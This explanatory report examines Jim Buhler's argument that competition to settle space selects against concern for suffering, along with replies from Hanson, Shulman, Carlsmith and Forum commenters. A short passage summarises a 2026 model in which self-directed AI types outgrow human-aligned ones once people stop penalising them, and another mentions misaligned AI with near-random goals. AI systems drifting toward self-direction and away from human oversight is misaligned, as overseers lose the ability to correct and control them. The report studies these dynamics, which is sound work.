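# Jim Buhler's argument that our successors may not care about suffering

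## What the argument says

In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jim Buhler argues that if civilizations compete to settle space, the competition will select against concern for suffering, all else equal. He calls this hypothesis the Upside-focused Colonist Curse. Agents who worry about the suffering they might cause will settle space more cautiously than agents who do not, and so they will lose ground. These agents may be human descendants, AI systems or aliens.

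The post is the fourth of five in a sequence, *What values will control the Future?*, that Buhler (2023) began in March of that year. The first post argues for trying to forecast the values of later people. The second, *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, argues against the hope that advanced civilizations will discover what is objectively right and then do it. Buhler lists seven conditions for that, from the existence of a moral truth to never drifting away from it, and doubts that all of them will hold. In a thought experiment, he imagines that Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which gives it something to promote and something to avoid, while France wants only to occupy as much of space as it can. Denmark has to divide its effort between spreading fast and making sure that its expansion does not go wrong, while France can put all its effort into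 speed. The argument in the fourth post has the same structure, with suffering as the thing to avoid.

Buhler writes for longtermists, people who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Some of them worry most about s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A future can contain that much suffering even if most of its inhabitants are happy, since one per cent of a vast population is still a vast number. Downside-focused moral views in practice put preventing bad outcomes first, while upside-focused views put creating very good futures first. Someone with an upside-focused view in this ordinary sense may still care a good deal about suffering, whereas the colonists in Buhler's central example do not care about it at all.

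### The Grabby Values Selection Thesis

The general principle comes from the third post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources and territory, since these help achieve it, but some goals give a stronger reason than others. An agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably settle more of space, or settle it more efficiently, than one that hates causing "space pollution". So, all else equal, the civilizations that expand most will tend to hold the values that most favor expansion, which Buhler calls grabby values.

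This selection can happen within a civilization, when groups with different values compete, the grabbier ones come to control more of the resources, and their values eventually become the civilization's values. It can also happen between civilizations, when those with grabbier values take more territory. Buhler thinks that which kind matters more depends mainly on value lock-in, a state in which the values that control a civilization stay fixed for a very long time. An early lock-in would leave only selection between civilizations. Without one, he expects selection within civilizations to matter far more, because there is much more room for it.

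Buhler says this general thesis "seems trivially true", but he is "pretty uncertain" how much the effect matters. These claims are consistent, because an effect can be real but too small to matter, like the bias of a coin that lands heads 50.0001 per cent of the time.

### Forerunners

The idea that a race for space would shape the values of the racers is older than Buhler's sequence, and he credits it to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of settlement in which "seeds" fly from one "oasis" (a star, say) to the next, grow a colony there, and launch more seeds. Let *x* be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, *T* the time between them, and *G* the expected number of seeds that one colony delivers to the next generation's place and time. Hanson shows that colonists at a stable leading edge must be following the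 strategy that solves

maximize *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

Suppose colonists at the front could more than replace themselves, so that *G* was above 1. Then some of them could trade a little growth for a little speed and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until no spare growth remains to trade. The colonists at the front therefore end up acting as if they valued staying there above everything else, whatever the first settlers wanted.

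This result depends on assumptions that Hanson states. Colonists' values must be diverse or changeable enough for selection to favor some over others, colonies must be free to act on their values, nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled oases, and the wave must travel long enough without meeting others. He says these assumptions are commonly considered but not the only reasonable ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the theme in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which sketches two ways competition could remove what people care about from the future. In one, minds copied onto computers outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nothing conscious is left. In the other, consciousness survives but leisure, love and art do not, because ceaseless drudgery is the fittest way to live. Bostrom used these outcomes to challenge the belief that evolution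 tends towards the good, not as predictions. He also pointed out that a type of agent can lose a competition without dying out, if its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. That kind of loss is enough for Buhler's argument too, because people who care about suffering could survive in large numbers and still control almost nothing.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe started from the race to build AI, where competition tempts developers to cut corners on safety. In *AI Governance* (2020), he observed that the same temptation arises for any human value that reduces competitive performance, and named the result "value erosion".

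Buhler considers his claim weaker than these, and so less open to dispute. Bostrom and Dafoe describe dynamics that could erode human values as a whole, whereas his argument requires only that concern about suffering disappear. He also thinks this concern is unusually vulnerable, because people who want to prevent s-risks have reason to be more hesitant about expanding into space than people who want to fill as many stars as possible with happy lives.

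His claim is weaker in only one respect, however. If competition wears away every value that disadvantages its holders at all, and concern for suffering does disadvantage them, then Buhler's curse follows from Dafoe's erosion. But Buhler also expects competition to wear away concern for suffering much faster than the love of pleasure, which does not follow from Dafoe's erosion. His later advice for longtermists relies on this difference. If both wore away at the same rate, there would be no reason to trust later agents to promote happiness while doubting that they would prevent suffering.

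### The two groups and the disvalue penalty

Buhler explains the mechanism with a story about two groups that compete for a planet, a solar system or some larger region. One group has humane values, which means it values things like pleasure and disvalues suffering. The other consists of positive utilitarians, who value things like pleasure and disvalue nothing. Both groups want to fill space with happy minds, but only the first objects to the suffering their expansion might also cause.

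Suppose that the humane group simply went for as much value as it could get, without watching for side effects. It predicts that it would then cause *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value, where *x* is greater than zero and the scale is such that, in the group's own eyes, one unit of value outweighs one unit of suffering. The ratio

*x*/10

is the group's disvalue penalty. Buhler leaves *x* open, but numbers help. If *x* is 2, the penalty is 0.2, and a thousand units of value come with 200 units of suffering. The humane group would still judge the venture worthwhile, though it would have good reason to look for a cleaner way of going about it. If *x* were 15, it would do better to stay at home than to expand carelessly.

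The penalty is zero for the positive utilitarians, however much suffering they cause, because suffering does not count against anything they want. The penalty therefore depends on a group's values as much as on the consequences of its actions, so two groups could do the same things with the same results and have different penalties.

The humane group spends time and resources working out how to settle space without causing much suffering, and whether to settle it at all. The positive utilitarians start at once. Under the Grabby Values Selection Thesis, we should expect their values to gain ground on the humane group's, and a group that gave suffering still more weight to fall further behind. Buhler compares this disadvantage to the "alignment tax" in AI development, the extra time and resources needed to make a system safe as well as capable. A larger tax makes the race harder to win. The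 two groups may be factions of one civilization or separate civilizations.

Buhler argues in a footnote that *x* should be greater than zero even though the humane group has no wish to create suffering. He imagines a man called Bob who values buildings and disvalues trees. Bob's expansion across space could produce a great many trees, even if the risk seems small. An error or a drift in his values could lead to the wrong thing being built on an enormous scale, or he could come into conflict with other powerful agents. Buhler thinks the risk is greater for suffering than for trees. Something like pain may be a useful training signal for many tasks. Minds that feel pleasure are similar to minds that suffer, so a small mistake in making one could produce the other. The technology for creating value on a large scale could also fall into the hands of sadists. Buhler acknowledges that a humane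 civilization could relieve suffering it found elsewhere as it spread, but he sets this aside because he thinks it is far easier to cause suffering than to reduce what other civilizations cause.

The disvalue penalty measures how much the humane group has at stake, but the outcome of the race depends on how much slower the group goes. A group with a great deal to lose might slow down only a little if its precautions take little time, or if most of them can wait until the race is over, an objection that Buhler anticipates.

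### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument needs more premises than the story makes visible.

1. Different values lead those who hold them to expand at different rates. (Near-truism.)
2. All else equal, those who expand faster end up with more territory and resources. (Near-truism.)
3. Agents with different values will compete to settle space, for long enough that the differences add up. (Empirical.)
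4. Expansion without caution would cause suffering, or a serious risk of it. (Empirical.)
5. Agents who disvalue suffering will take precautions, and these will cost them ground in the race. (Empirical.)
6. Agents who do not disvalue suffering have no such reason to take precautions. (Near-truism.)

Conclusion: all else equal, competition to settle space selects against concern for suffering.

Buhler calls this conclusion "almost trivially true" to the extent that the curse is a likely implication of the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. That condition matters a good deal because the general thesis is not about suffering. Getting from the thesis to the curse depends on two further claims, that careless expansion causes suffering and that agents who avoid causing it expand less. These are claims about technology, conflict and the behaviour of agents nobody has observed.

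Suppose two groups are alike in technology, patience, head start and luck, but only one cares about suffering. That group has an extra constraint on how it may expand, and adding a constraint to a maximization problem can never raise the maximum. It is therefore nearly trivial that concern for suffering gives no advantage in this comparison. But a constraint can leave the maximum unchanged, so Buhler still has to show that the concern is a real handicap, and he tries to do so in most of his replies to objections.

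Buhler says he is "deeply uncertain" how large the handicap is compared with everything else that shapes a civilization's values. The Forum's topic page, *Upside-focused Colonist Curse*, also defines the curse as a "potential" dynamic whose significance is unclear. Buhler's proposals about what longtermists should work on apply only if the effect is large.

### What Buhler does not claim

The post's title includes the word "may", and its text is even more guarded. Readers who know only the title could still take the post for a forecast that the people or machines of the far future will be callous or cruel.

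Buhler's main case is indifference rather than cruelty. The positive utilitarians bear no one ill will and would gladly create happy minds, but they don't care about the suffering that comes with it. In a footnote, Buhler adds that some agents might come to value the suffering their expansion causes, because they think it is part of life or that joy means nothing without it. His example is Niander Wallace, the industrialist in the film *Blade Runner 2049*. Competition might favour such agents even more strongly than indifferent ones, since they would welcome the suffering that haste causes.

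In a later reply to a commenter, Maxime Riché, Buhler distinguished three forms of the curse. In the extreme form, agents value suffering. In the strong form, they are roughly indifferent to it. In the weak form, they still care about it, but much less than people do now. The wording of the original post shifts. Its opening summary refers to "relatively low levels of concern for suffering", which fits the weak form, but its discussion of implications refers to "negligible concern", which doesn't fit that form.

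Buhler's argument also applies only to the largest futures, where there is most to create or affect. It has no bearing on what people will value if humanity dies out early or stays on Earth. Buhler does not estimate how probable the largest futures are. Longtermists give them attention even if they are unlikely, because so much would be at stake.

Finally, the claim holds all else equal, and Buhler remarks that all else is probably not equal. A civilization could be under this pressure throughout its history and still end up more concerned about suffering than people are today, if stronger influences pushed its values in the opposite direction.

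## Does concern for suffering slow an expanding civilization?

A humane group could compete for territory just as positive utilitarians do, and address suffering afterward. If it can do this without loss, its concern for suffering doesn't put it at a disadvantage. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the convergent preemptive colonization argument. According to this argument, agents with very different goals would all take territory first and decide what to do with it later.

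### Expand first, act on your values later

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman compared two imaginary civilizations that start near each other in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then spend resources on happiness.

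On this plan, only some extra information aboard their probes slows the Eudaimonians. A self-replicating probe needs engines, fuel, factories, shielding and an AI system with a vast store of astronomical and technical data. Instructions to create happy lives at the end, or to obey later orders from home, might add one part in a billion to the data. Since the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow travel by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would make more difference.

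In an endless universe, a civilization even a trillionth slower than its rival would eventually be surrounded and lose nearly everything beyond it. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, and no probe can ever catch those more than some billions of light-years off, so the race ends before the gap can grow large. Shulman also expected the Eudaimonians' goals to survive the journey. Living things mutate, but computers can compare redundant copies and correct the errors, so selection has much less variation to act on.

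Locusts would also use up resources to expand faster, dismantling whole solar systems for a tiny chance of helping the colonists at the front. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do the same early on, wherever they gained more than they lost, and would stop as the universe filled up.

Robin Hanson agreed, in a comment on Shulman's post, that a group could keep a large share of the unburned resources this way. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a colony for its own ends only once the colony was too far behind the front to make a difference there. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. But one reply pointed out that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient human.

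The Eudaimonians must also be able to hold their territory once they stop racing. Sandberg (2018) assumes they can in *Space races*, a technical report on how fast a civilization could settle the universe. Defenders who can convert matter into energy could destroy their resources rather than give them up, leaving an invader with a loss. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, he says people often assure him that defence beats attack in space, and he wonders how they know. If they are wrong, peaceful civilizations might have to keep arming themselves against Locusts indefinitely.

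Buhler finds some of Shulman's assumptions poorly supported but takes the argument seriously, and relies on it to claim that competition would do little to weaken the love of pleasure. For his own position to work, Shulman's argument must hold for creating happiness but not for preventing suffering. Shulman's story allows this, since his Eudaimonians differ from the Locusts in what they want to create, and he says little about what they want to avoid.

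### Why prevention might not wait

Buhler concedes that the humane group could postpone some of its work, such as finding out how to create happy minds without incidental suffering, but he gives several reasons why it could not postpone everything.

Postponement requires patience, but positive utilitarians need patience too, because they also have to put off creating happy minds. Impatience would hurt both groups in a race against Locusts. It gives the humane group no special disadvantage unless its members are less patient than positive utilitarians, and Buhler doesn't argue that they are.

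Conflict is a better example, because a civilization has to think about how to avoid it before meeting its rivals. How much this thinking slows expansion depends on when they meet. If the nearest rival is billions of light-years away, scholars at home can study the problem while the probes travel, then send instructions to the colonies behind the front. Rivals in the same solar system would not have that time. The positive utilitarians also have good reason to avoid ruinous wars, so only the humane group's extra caution puts it at a disadvantage.

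The humane group also can't put off dealing with suffering that the expansion itself produces. Its probes and factories might run on software that suffers, or simulate minds that suffer, and relief a billion years later wouldn't undo that suffering. I think Buhler's case is strongest here, provided that such minds would be useful, which is disputed.

The amount of suffering may be small, however, because probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. A group that accepts some suffering for the sake of much more happiness might tolerate it and expand at full speed. Its values would then survive the competition, but the suffering would still happen.

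Values can also drift, or a hostile agent can tamper with them. Buhler argues that the humane group has more to lose from this, because an attempt to create happy minds that goes slightly wrong could create suffering ones. Positive utilitarians would also devote resources to error correction, since they would lose everything they wanted if their values drifted. But the worst they can end up with, by their own standards, is nothing, while the humane group can end up with something far worse, so it should devote more resources to protection. Carlsmith makes the related point that agents who don't mind what their successors value can skip this protection altogether. Shulman's error-correcting codes help only partly, because they preserve a faulty instruction as accurately as a sound one.

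Buhler's next reason is that people who care about suffering today tend to have doubts about settling space at all. He thinks the same may be true of our successors and of aliens, but he offers no evidence for extending the pattern that far. If it does hold, it could matter more than any delay, because a civilization that stays home gains no territory in space.

Finally, the humane group may care more about suffering it causes than about suffering it fails to prevent. Many people think this way, and for them "if we don't settle it, someone worse will" is a weak reason to hurry. But a group can care deeply about suffering without holding this moral belief.

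Buhler notes that readers need not accept all these points to agree with him. Any one of them would be enough to show that concern for suffering is a handicap. But he doesn't say how much time or territory a civilization would lose by taking each precaution, so he hasn't shown that the handicap is large.

Buhler also considers whether people who care about suffering could join the positive utilitarians and urge caution from within. He expects them to try, but to lose influence gradually because they would hold the project back. Those who remained would have changed their values or would not push very hard. This is plausible if the project has close rivals and caution would slow it considerably. If caution would slow it only slightly, the positive utilitarians have little reason to exclude anyone for urging it, since they have nothing against preventing suffering.

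In a comment on the post, Will Aldred suggested that suffering-focused agents might prevail by destruction, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread outwards and be unstoppable. Buhler replied that he had not really considered this, but that selection for such values, at least within a civilization, seemed more complex and fragile than selection for indifference to suffering.

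### When is caution worth the lost territory?

This example is this report's, not Buhler's. Suppose that each unit of territory yields one unit of value, and that one unit of suffering cancels one unit of value. If the humane group races, it wins territory *R*, with *p* units of suffering per unit of territory. If it is cautious, it wins a smaller territory *C*, with a lower rate of suffering *q*. Racing is then worth *R*(1 − *p*) to the group, and caution is worth *C*(1 − *q*).

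If the territory it loses stays empty, caution pays when

*C*(1 − *q*) > *R*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.02, *C* has to be more than 0.8/0.98 of *R*, or about 82 per cent. The group would give up to about 18 per cent of its territory to be careful.

In Buhler's story, however, rivals take the lost territory. Suppose they fill it with the same pleasures, at the penalty *p*. An impartial humane group values happiness whoever creates it, so it still counts the lost territory as worth (*R* − *C*)(1 − *p*). Compared with racing, caution now gains it

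*C*(*p* − *q*),

which is positive as long as the group keeps any territory at all. By racing carelessly, it would only do what its rivals were going to do anyway. It therefore gains from caution however much ground it loses, and a group that reasons this way could knowingly let its rivals take over most of space. If the rivals would cause more suffering than the humane group's own careless expansion, it has more reason to hold its ground.

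But if prevention can wait, the group can race first, win *R*, and reduce the penalty to *q* afterwards. This is worth *R*(1 − *q*), more than either careless racing or early caution, with or without rivals.

The group may be able to make only part of the improvement from *p* to *q* after the race. Let *s* be the share it can still make. Assuming again that rivals would fill the lost territory, early caution beats racing first only when *C*/*R* is greater than *s*, whatever *p* and *q* are. The table gives the largest loss of territory that the group should accept.

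| Share of prevention that can wait | If lost territory stays empty (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.02) | If rivals fill it at penalty *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 18% | Anything short of all of it |
| Half | About 9% | 50% |
| Nine tenths | About 2% | 10% |
| All | None | None |

Buhler's premise thus depends heavily on how much of the effort to prevent suffering can be postponed. His examples make it likely that some of it can't be, but they don't show whether that share is a tenth or nearly all.

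### How much does a delay cost?

Shulman's figure of a trillionth accounts for carrying instructions, but not for the time it takes to work out what they should be. A lag of a hundredth of a light-year is the same as setting out less than four days late. A civilization that spent 1,000 years thinking about suffering before it launched anything would be delayed about 100,000 times as long.

Whether even that delay matters depends on the distance between the competitors. Suppose two civilizations live 10 light-years apart and can both expand at close to the speed of light. If one waits 1,000 years, it loses the race, because the other arrives in its home system about 990 years before it is ready to leave.

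If the two civilizations were instead two billion light-years apart and left at the same time, each would travel a billion light-years before they met, ignoring the expansion of the universe. A 1,000-year delay by one of them would move the border by 500 light-years, a negligible loss. This may be closer to our own situation. According to *Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence* (2021), Hanson has estimated that our nearest expanding neighbours are one to four billion light-years away.

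Over such distances even the most eager racers have reason to wait. Sandberg shows that if a ship has to travel a distance *L*, it is worth waiting a time *d* to raise its speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂ when

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*.

On a journey of a billion light-years at near the speed of light, a one-in-a-billion increase in speed justifies waiting a year to launch, and a one-in-a-million increase justifies waiting 1,000 years. Competing groups might therefore all wait until their technology is mature, and the humane group could use that time to think about suffering.

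Speed may also stop giving any group an advantage. One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* pointed out that with a good enough engine, mildly and extremely expansionist civilizations would both spread at roughly the speed of light. Sandberg discusses limits that dust and radiation would set on any probe made of ordinary matter. Once two groups reach the limit, neither can outrun the other by using more resources.

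Repeated delays set a civilization back much more than a single delay. If it paused for a year at every stop, and its stops were 10 light-years apart, it would fall 100 million years behind over a billion light-years. How far the humane group falls behind therefore depends heavily on whether it can design its safeguards once and copy them into every probe, or has to stop and think at each new star.

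Small handicaps are also more dangerous among groups that start from the same place. In Sandberg's simplest model, two groups of one species race for the same targets, and the group with more resources wins them all, because it can match every probe its rival sends and make its own slightly faster. If the two began as equals, the humane group could lose the race by using even a modest amount of its resources to prevent suffering, at least until both reached the speed limit. According to a reader's summary of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, whoever first starts a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star, also has a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A delay that would be trivial between galaxies could determine who starts one first.

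### Is suffering useful for expansion?

If the fastest way to expand involves no suffering, the humane group has much less to be cautious about. Ben West argued in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (2017) that people are generally lazy rather than evil, and cause suffering when it is the easy way to get what they want. As technology improves, the easy way tends to stop involving suffering. Cars and trucks replaced mules, and meat grown without a conscious animal may one day be cheaper than factory-farmed meat.

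Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, replied that trucks replaced mules because of mules' physical limits, not because they suffered. An unconscious mule with the same body would have been just as inferior to a truck. The trend is therefore weak evidence about digital minds, which would not have those limits.

West answered with the example of quicksort, a fast method of sorting a list. Quicksort presumably involves no suffering, and West would expect an algorithm that suffered while sorting to be slower. West didn't know whether the same would be true of more complex tasks, but would have been surprised if Buhler were more than 90 per cent sure that it wouldn't. Buhler was sympathetic, but said the example showed at most that suffering is an inefficient way to motivate an algorithm. Suffering might still be useful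 for other purposes, such as experiments in which sentience is important.

A commenter on West's post suggested that suffering might be connected with learning, so a probe that had to learn about unfamiliar places might need something like pain. West was surprised by the idea that learning would require suffering, but later became more worried that suffering could be useful. He imagined that the most efficient maker of paperclips might be one that is very sad about the lack of them.

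Buhler's premise requires that suffering help a civilization expand and that the painless alternatives be worse. Another commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compared full technological development to the summit of a mountain. Nobody knows how many paths lead to the top. If there are many, a civilization that refuses to create suffering can choose a different one, but if the only path requires software that suffers, the civilizations that refuse will end up under the power of those that don't.

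West's second argument is that technology will reduce the effort it takes to avoid suffering. Buhler tentatively accepts this argument, though he considers it weak on its own. It still counts against his premise, because if avoiding suffering takes little effort, a civilization that avoids it is at little disadvantage to one that doesn't.

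## How strong would the selection be, and what could stop it?

Even a small handicap can decide a long contest, because its effects compound. Suppose the humane group and the positive utilitarians start level, and in each round of competition the humane group's territory grows by a factor 1 − *s* relative to its rivals'. After *n* rounds the ratio of its territory to theirs is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

Buhler gives no figures, but the strength of the selection depends on *s* and the number of rounds. If *s* is 1 per cent, the humane group holds almost half of everything after one round, about 27 per cent after 100 rounds, and about one part in 23,000 after 1,000. If *s* is a trillionth, which is Shulman's guess at the disadvantage of carrying extra instructions, the humane group still has 99.9 per cent as much as its rivals after a billion rounds. The calculation assumes that the groups go on competing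 and that their values stay different, and critics have questioned both assumptions.

### Who would compete, and for how long?

Lock-in aside, Buhler ranks selection within a civilization above selection between civilizations because he thinks there is more room for it, a point he credits to Hanson. Two civilizations a billion light-years apart may meet only once, after each has settled most of what it ever will, so they would go through very few rounds of selection. Factions, companies and colonies within one civilization could compete for thousands of generations. There may also be no second civilization. Carlsmith thinks the most natural explanation for our not having seen aliens is that life is extremely rare, and he guesses that nobody else is within reach.

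Buhler also expects advanced AI to make selection within a civilization faster and stronger, though his only support is a footnote to Dafoe. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models one way this could happen. Its model follows a population of AI types, some aligned with people and others self-directed, after people can no longer penalise the self-directed ones by refusing to deploy them. If people then reward all types alike, the self-directed share grows on average, and it grows faster the more AI generations fit into one human generation. Developers already replace their models within months, so a thousand AI generations might not take very long. The model concerns loyalty to people rather than concern for suffering, but similar arithmetic would apply to any value that slows its holders' growth. The model also supports one of the critics' points, because selection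 in it cannot produce a type that nobody has introduced.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) comes closer to Buhler's case. If some countries gave digital beings legal protection, countries without such qualms could pull ahead, and the competition might favour "the least morally conscientious actors".

But AI may not be under this kind of pressure. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), natural selection made organisms selfish, whereas people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive rather than domineering. This is a reason to doubt that AI systems would start a race for territory on their own. It is less reassuring about suffering, because a submissive system would serve a callous owner as readily as a kind one. The argument also holds only as long as people select the systems.

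In a Forum comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster formerly at OpenAI, guessed that selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. His only evidence was our own civilization. He wrote that the people trying to control artificial general intelligence (AGI) seem grabbier than average but not drastically so, and that even this could change if the US government nationalised the AGI projects.

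Buhler asked whether Kokotajlo was assuming that the first AGI's values would be fixed forever. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he was. He said that selection for grabby values seems to need many diverse agents competing over a long period, with the more successful ones reproducing or gaining influence, and he asked what would bring that about.

Buhler describes a world in which AGI stays under its makers' control and the makers disagree. Some are pure grabbers, who want territory more or less for its own sake, while others are safe grabbers, who want it only if they can take it safely. The AGI helps each side in proportion to its size. Buhler expects the pure grabbers to prevail, whether the two sides race or the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project and urge caution from within. He adds that nobody should expect to see this yet, since the race for space hasn't begun.

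This answers Kokotajlo's question but limits the argument to fewer scenarios. Buhler accepts that the race will happen only if AGI roughly does what its makers want and its values remain open to change. The makers must also fail to reach a settlement, even though they have an AGI that works for both sides and could help them negotiate. And if one group gains sole control of the AGI, it may have no competitor.

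Will Aldred considered AI that does not do what its makers want in another comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. Natural selection, cultural evolution and the need to avoid self-destruction shape the values of a biological civilization. A misaligned AI might replace those values with ones much closer to a random draw, which would undo much of the earlier selection. But most goals drawn at random would include no concern for suffering, so the future could turn out as Buhler fears even without a race for space.

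### Could a civilization call off the race?

Value lock-in would end selection within a civilization, but it would preserve whatever values the people in charge held at the time. It would protect concern for suffering if they had it, and could otherwise exclude it permanently. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay that the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote for Forethought's *Better Futures* series, therefore treats early lock-in as a danger. It also warns of the opposite danger, that humanity never chooses its future and evolutionary forces determine it instead.

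Even without lock-in, the pressure to expand may not reach most of the population. A commenter on *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* objected that Hanson's model describes colonists at the edge of a wave of settlement. People in the interior may descend from fast expanders, but they no longer have to expand fast, and in the long run they far outnumber those at the edge. If a civilization fills a sphere with a radius of a billion light-years, the outermost million light-years make up 0.3 per cent of its volume.

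The commenter added that a civilization can't use the same surplus for both rapid expansion and internal competition, so if its members compete with each other as hard as they can, they have nothing left for settling space.

Buhler replied that he was claiming only that those keenest on settling space will settle more of it, and that he needed to think more about the rest. The commenter answered that this claim implies little about what happens afterwards. If values don't drift at all, most members of a mature civilization will be about as expansionist as the most expansionist of the first colonists, but no more so. If values drift widely, ruthless colonists may expand outwards at close to the speed of light, but selection in the vast interior behind them will favour long-term survival and efficient use of materials.

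The objection makes it less likely that competition would push everyone's values to an extreme, but it does not show that people in the interior would care about suffering. They would inherit their ancestors' values, and a concern their ancestors lost wouldn't necessarily return once competition for territory had moved elsewhere. They might also use software that suffers if it works best. Since most minds would live in the interior, Buhler needs to explain what would happen there, and he doesn't.

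A government might also forbid the race. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Buhler's main post, imagined a valuable island appearing in the ocean today, and guessed that no country would let another claim it. A humane government could likewise leave space unsettled and stop its citizens from settling it. It might send military probes to keep other civilizations out of empty regions. Hanson's model assumes there is no such enforcement. Guthmann recognised that if a government lost control for a while, it might never catch the settlers who got away. Whether it could catch them would depend on each side's technology, so he wanted Buhler to consider five to ten different technology levels.

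Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require much control over competition, though he finds the prospect frightening. When a race leaves every competitor worse off, they all have a reason to agree to stop. An agent that wants growth for its own sake has no such reason, so others would have to prevent it from arising or becoming powerful. Any authority able to do that could also impose tyranny or stagnation.

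Positive utilitarians should be easier to deal with. They want happy minds rather than growth, and Guthmann pointed out that careless expansion could lock in a poor way of turning resources into happiness, which they would regret too. They also don't object to preventing suffering, so a humane group could offer them something in return for taking precautions. Forethought calls this moral trade. In one of its examples, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. Each side gets nearly everything it wants, even if one side is much smaller. Superintelligent AI might also make unbreakable contracts. But the humane group would have to bargain while it still had something to offer, and a ruthless rival might threaten to cause suffering to get better terms.

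### Why has it not happened already?

A commenter named Daryl told Buhler that if concern for suffering is a handicap, one might expect competition to have removed it long ago. Buhler answered that people in rich countries live in what Hanson has called the "Dream Time", an unusual period in which they can value almost anything and still survive. He doubts that this period will last, especially if humanity starts to settle space.

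This explains why the pressure is weak now, but not why the concern survived earlier, when most people lived much closer to subsistence. Perhaps it survived because it mainly covered relatives and allies, whom it was useful to protect. Guthmann observed in another exchange that nearly every known species is selfish or cares only about very close relatives. If so, concern for strangers, animals and digital minds is most at risk, because they can do less in return.

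Daryl also questioned whether spending effort on something other than growth always makes a group less competitive. Daryl said, without citing evidence, that religious people put a lot of effort into their religion yet seem to be happier and healthier and to have more children. Buhler replied that religions would have spread much less if their followers had cared more about the suffering of the people they were trying to convert, but admitted that this was anecdotal.

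Both of them could be right. Religious practice may strengthen a community enough to make up for the effort it takes, so we can't judge how much a value handicaps a group only by the effort it demands. Concern for suffering might bring similar benefits, for example by making a group more trustworthy, but Daryl's example doesn't establish that. A commenter called CMD would want to see that selection for grabby values could account for many important facts about the past before treating it as a dominant influence on the far future, which Buhler's posts do not try to show.

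### Would reflection protect concern for suffering?

Advanced civilizations might also keep their concern for suffering because they had thought carefully about ethics and concluded that suffering is bad. Buhler thinks we can't count on this. In *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, he lists what would have to be true for a civilization to do what is objectively best:

1. There is a moral truth.
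2. It is possible to find it and recognise it as such.
3. The civilization finds something that it recognises as a moral truth.
4. It accepts this unconditionally, even if it is highly counterintuitive.
5. What it found really is the moral truth.
6. It succeeds in acting on it.
7. It never drifts away from it.

Buhler assigns no probabilities. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21 per cent. Even a civilization that met all seven would be in the position of Denmark in his thought experiment, which has something to avoid while France thinks only about territory. The Danes might even conclude that they should not settle space at all, because the risk of a terrible conflict with France was too high.

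However, this standard is higher than concern for suffering requires. A civilization could be wrong about much of ethics and still believe that agony is bad. One commenter pointed out that humans fail several of these conditions and yet moral facts still influence them in ways that matter, and Buhler agreed.

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, argued that the truth might also give its followers a competitive advantage. Dai suggested that there may be a general way of discovering philosophical truths, called "doing philosophy", and that a civilization may need to be good at it, and generally motivated by the results, to become truly powerful. Dai's example was that philosophy helped the West dominate the Earth by leading to logic and science. Dai was very uncertain about all this.

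Buhler conceded that he hadn't seriously considered selection in favour of acting on the moral truth, and that it might be stronger than the selection he had described. But he noted that a civilization's power has no bearing on whether a moral truth exists or whether anyone can find it. He also thought Dai's argument required the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, to be almost completely false. One reply suggested that the thesis could be false for agents produced by natural selection and true for those produced by certain kinds of machine learning. In that case, Dai's argument would offer more hope about aliens and biological humans than about AI.

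In a comment on Buhler's main post, dotsam offered a related argument from the physicist David Deutsch. To keep expanding, a civilization must keep creating knowledge, which requires tolerance, rationality and respect for the truth. A society with fixed ideas accumulates errors and eventually fails to learn what it needs to know, while one that corrects its errors will make moral as well as scientific progress. The error-correcting society will therefore either value reducing suffering or have a good moral explanation for not doing so.

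The claim about knowledge is plausible as long as expansion depends on new discoveries. It may no longer hold once technology is mature, and most settlement could come after that. The claim about moral progress is harder to accept. A society might welcome criticism of its physics, because its growth depends on getting physics right, but ignore criticism of how it treats beings that have no say.

The history of the West is a partial test of both arguments. A critic of Dai's view, commenting on *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, pointed out that the West's rise involved genocides in the Americas, colonization and two world wars, and that the treatment of farmed animals seems to have grown steadily worse. In the critic's view, logic and science mattered because they made the West powerful, through inventions such as firearms and better boats, rather than because they made it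 good.

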